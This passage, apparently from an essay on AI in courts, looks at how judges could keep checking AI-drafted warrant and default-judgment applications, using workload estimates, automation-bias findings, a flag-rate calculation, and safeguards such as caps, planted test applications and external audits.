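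Courts could hire more people or make applicants wait. Utah has about 150 judges who can review warrants, so a tenfold rise at ten minutes each, the 70 hours a day in the table, would take each judge less than half an hour. Courts could handle that mainly with money and scheduling. A hundredfold rise would take almost five hours a day from every judge, and no state could manage that without many more judges. But courts don't always pay for even small improvements. Los Angeles receives up to 30,000 requests for default judgment in debt cases each year. At four minutes each, they take about 2,000 hours, roughly one full-time job. At the average of 14 minutes that the researchers' assistants took, they would require about three and a half jobs.

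AI could also help judges check the actions they are asked to approve. Worledge and colleagues provide better evidence for this than Posner and Saran because they measured how accurate people were with an assistant's help, while Posner and Saran tested a model alone. The assistant used an older model, and newer ones would probably do better.

A judge may also develop automation bias toward her own assistant and stop doubting an application because the assistant hasn't flagged it. Students in the simulator often made this kind of omission error, but the law students showed at most a faint sign of it. On one requirement, the debtor's address, law students with the assistant caught 12 of 19 defects and those without it caught 13.

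Whether the assistant helps overall depends on how many flaws it finds. Suppose a judge working alone catches 40% of flawed applications. With an assistant, she refuses 90% of the flawed applications it flags but catches only 10% of those it doesn't. If the assistant flags a share *a* of the flawed applications, her detection rate is

0.9*a* + 0.1(1 − *a*) = 0.1 + 0.8*a*

In this hypothetical example, an assistant that flags 80% of the flawed applications raises the judge's detection rate from 40% to 74%, while one that flags 20% lowers it to 26%. The assistant has to flag more than 37.5% to improve on the judge working alone. This is why a court shouldn't use the same model, or a closely related one, to write applications and to check them. A checker that catches most flaws in general might still flag very few of the ones that both models share.

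### Safeguards for courts

A cap on requests would limit the judges' workload. If each of Utah's eight on-call judges spent three hours a day on warrants and took ten minutes over each, they could decide 144 a day, more than three times the volume in January 2020. Under a cap, police would have to choose their strongest applications. They might also combine several searches in one application or claim that more searches were urgent, so the court would have to count each place or account separately and audit the claims of urgency. The effect of the US disability agency's caps is unclear, so they provide little evidence on whether a cap would improve decisions.

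Planted test applications would measure whether judges notice flaws. The court would tell judges that some applications are fake, and the system would cancel any approved fake before police could act on it. Fifty tests a month would take judges about two and a half hours in total. If judges caught 20 of the 50, the true detection rate would probably lie between 28% and 54%, which is precise enough to reveal a serious problem across the court but not to assess an individual judge. Axon already has a product that inserts errors into drafts to test police officers, although its errors are unlike those that AI tends to make. A court would need realistic errors, and would have to keep changing them so that judges didn't get better at finding only the planted kinds.

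An opposing advocate could look for what the application leaves out. At ten times Utah's volume, reviewing a random 5% of applications would mean about 21 a day. At two hours each, the state would need five or six full-time lawyers, who would also need access to the underlying evidence. A second AI system could argue against the remaining 95% cheaply, but it might make the same mistakes as the first and overwhelm judges with trivial objections.

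Judges could also decide before they see the AI's reasoning. The screen would show the evidence first, and the system's argument only after the judge had recorded whether she thought the evidence established probable cause. This should reduce anchoring, and it would leave a record of how often the argument changed her mind. But an AI system that selected the evidence would still have influenced her, and reading the evidence first takes longer than skimming a conclusion. Worledge and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with 206 law students in which highlighting passages in legal complaints cut the time taken by 30% without a measured loss of quality, while AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality. A court might therefore save judges time by highlighting passages in the original documents without adding a conclusion.

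Later audits are the best way to find repeated flaws, because an auditor can compare many drafts side by side. If a flaw affects 2% of applications, a random sample of about 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one example. To recognise the flaw, the auditors need the original recordings and documents as well as the drafts. They should also come from outside the court, to avoid the conflict of interest that may have undermined checks at the US veterans' appeals board.

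An audit comes too late for people police have already searched, but it can protect others if the court has the power to suspend the drafting system until its developers fix the flaw. A court could also use planted tests and audits to learn whether its judges catch enough flaws to justify accepting more applications, so it would be sensible to start both before raising any cap.
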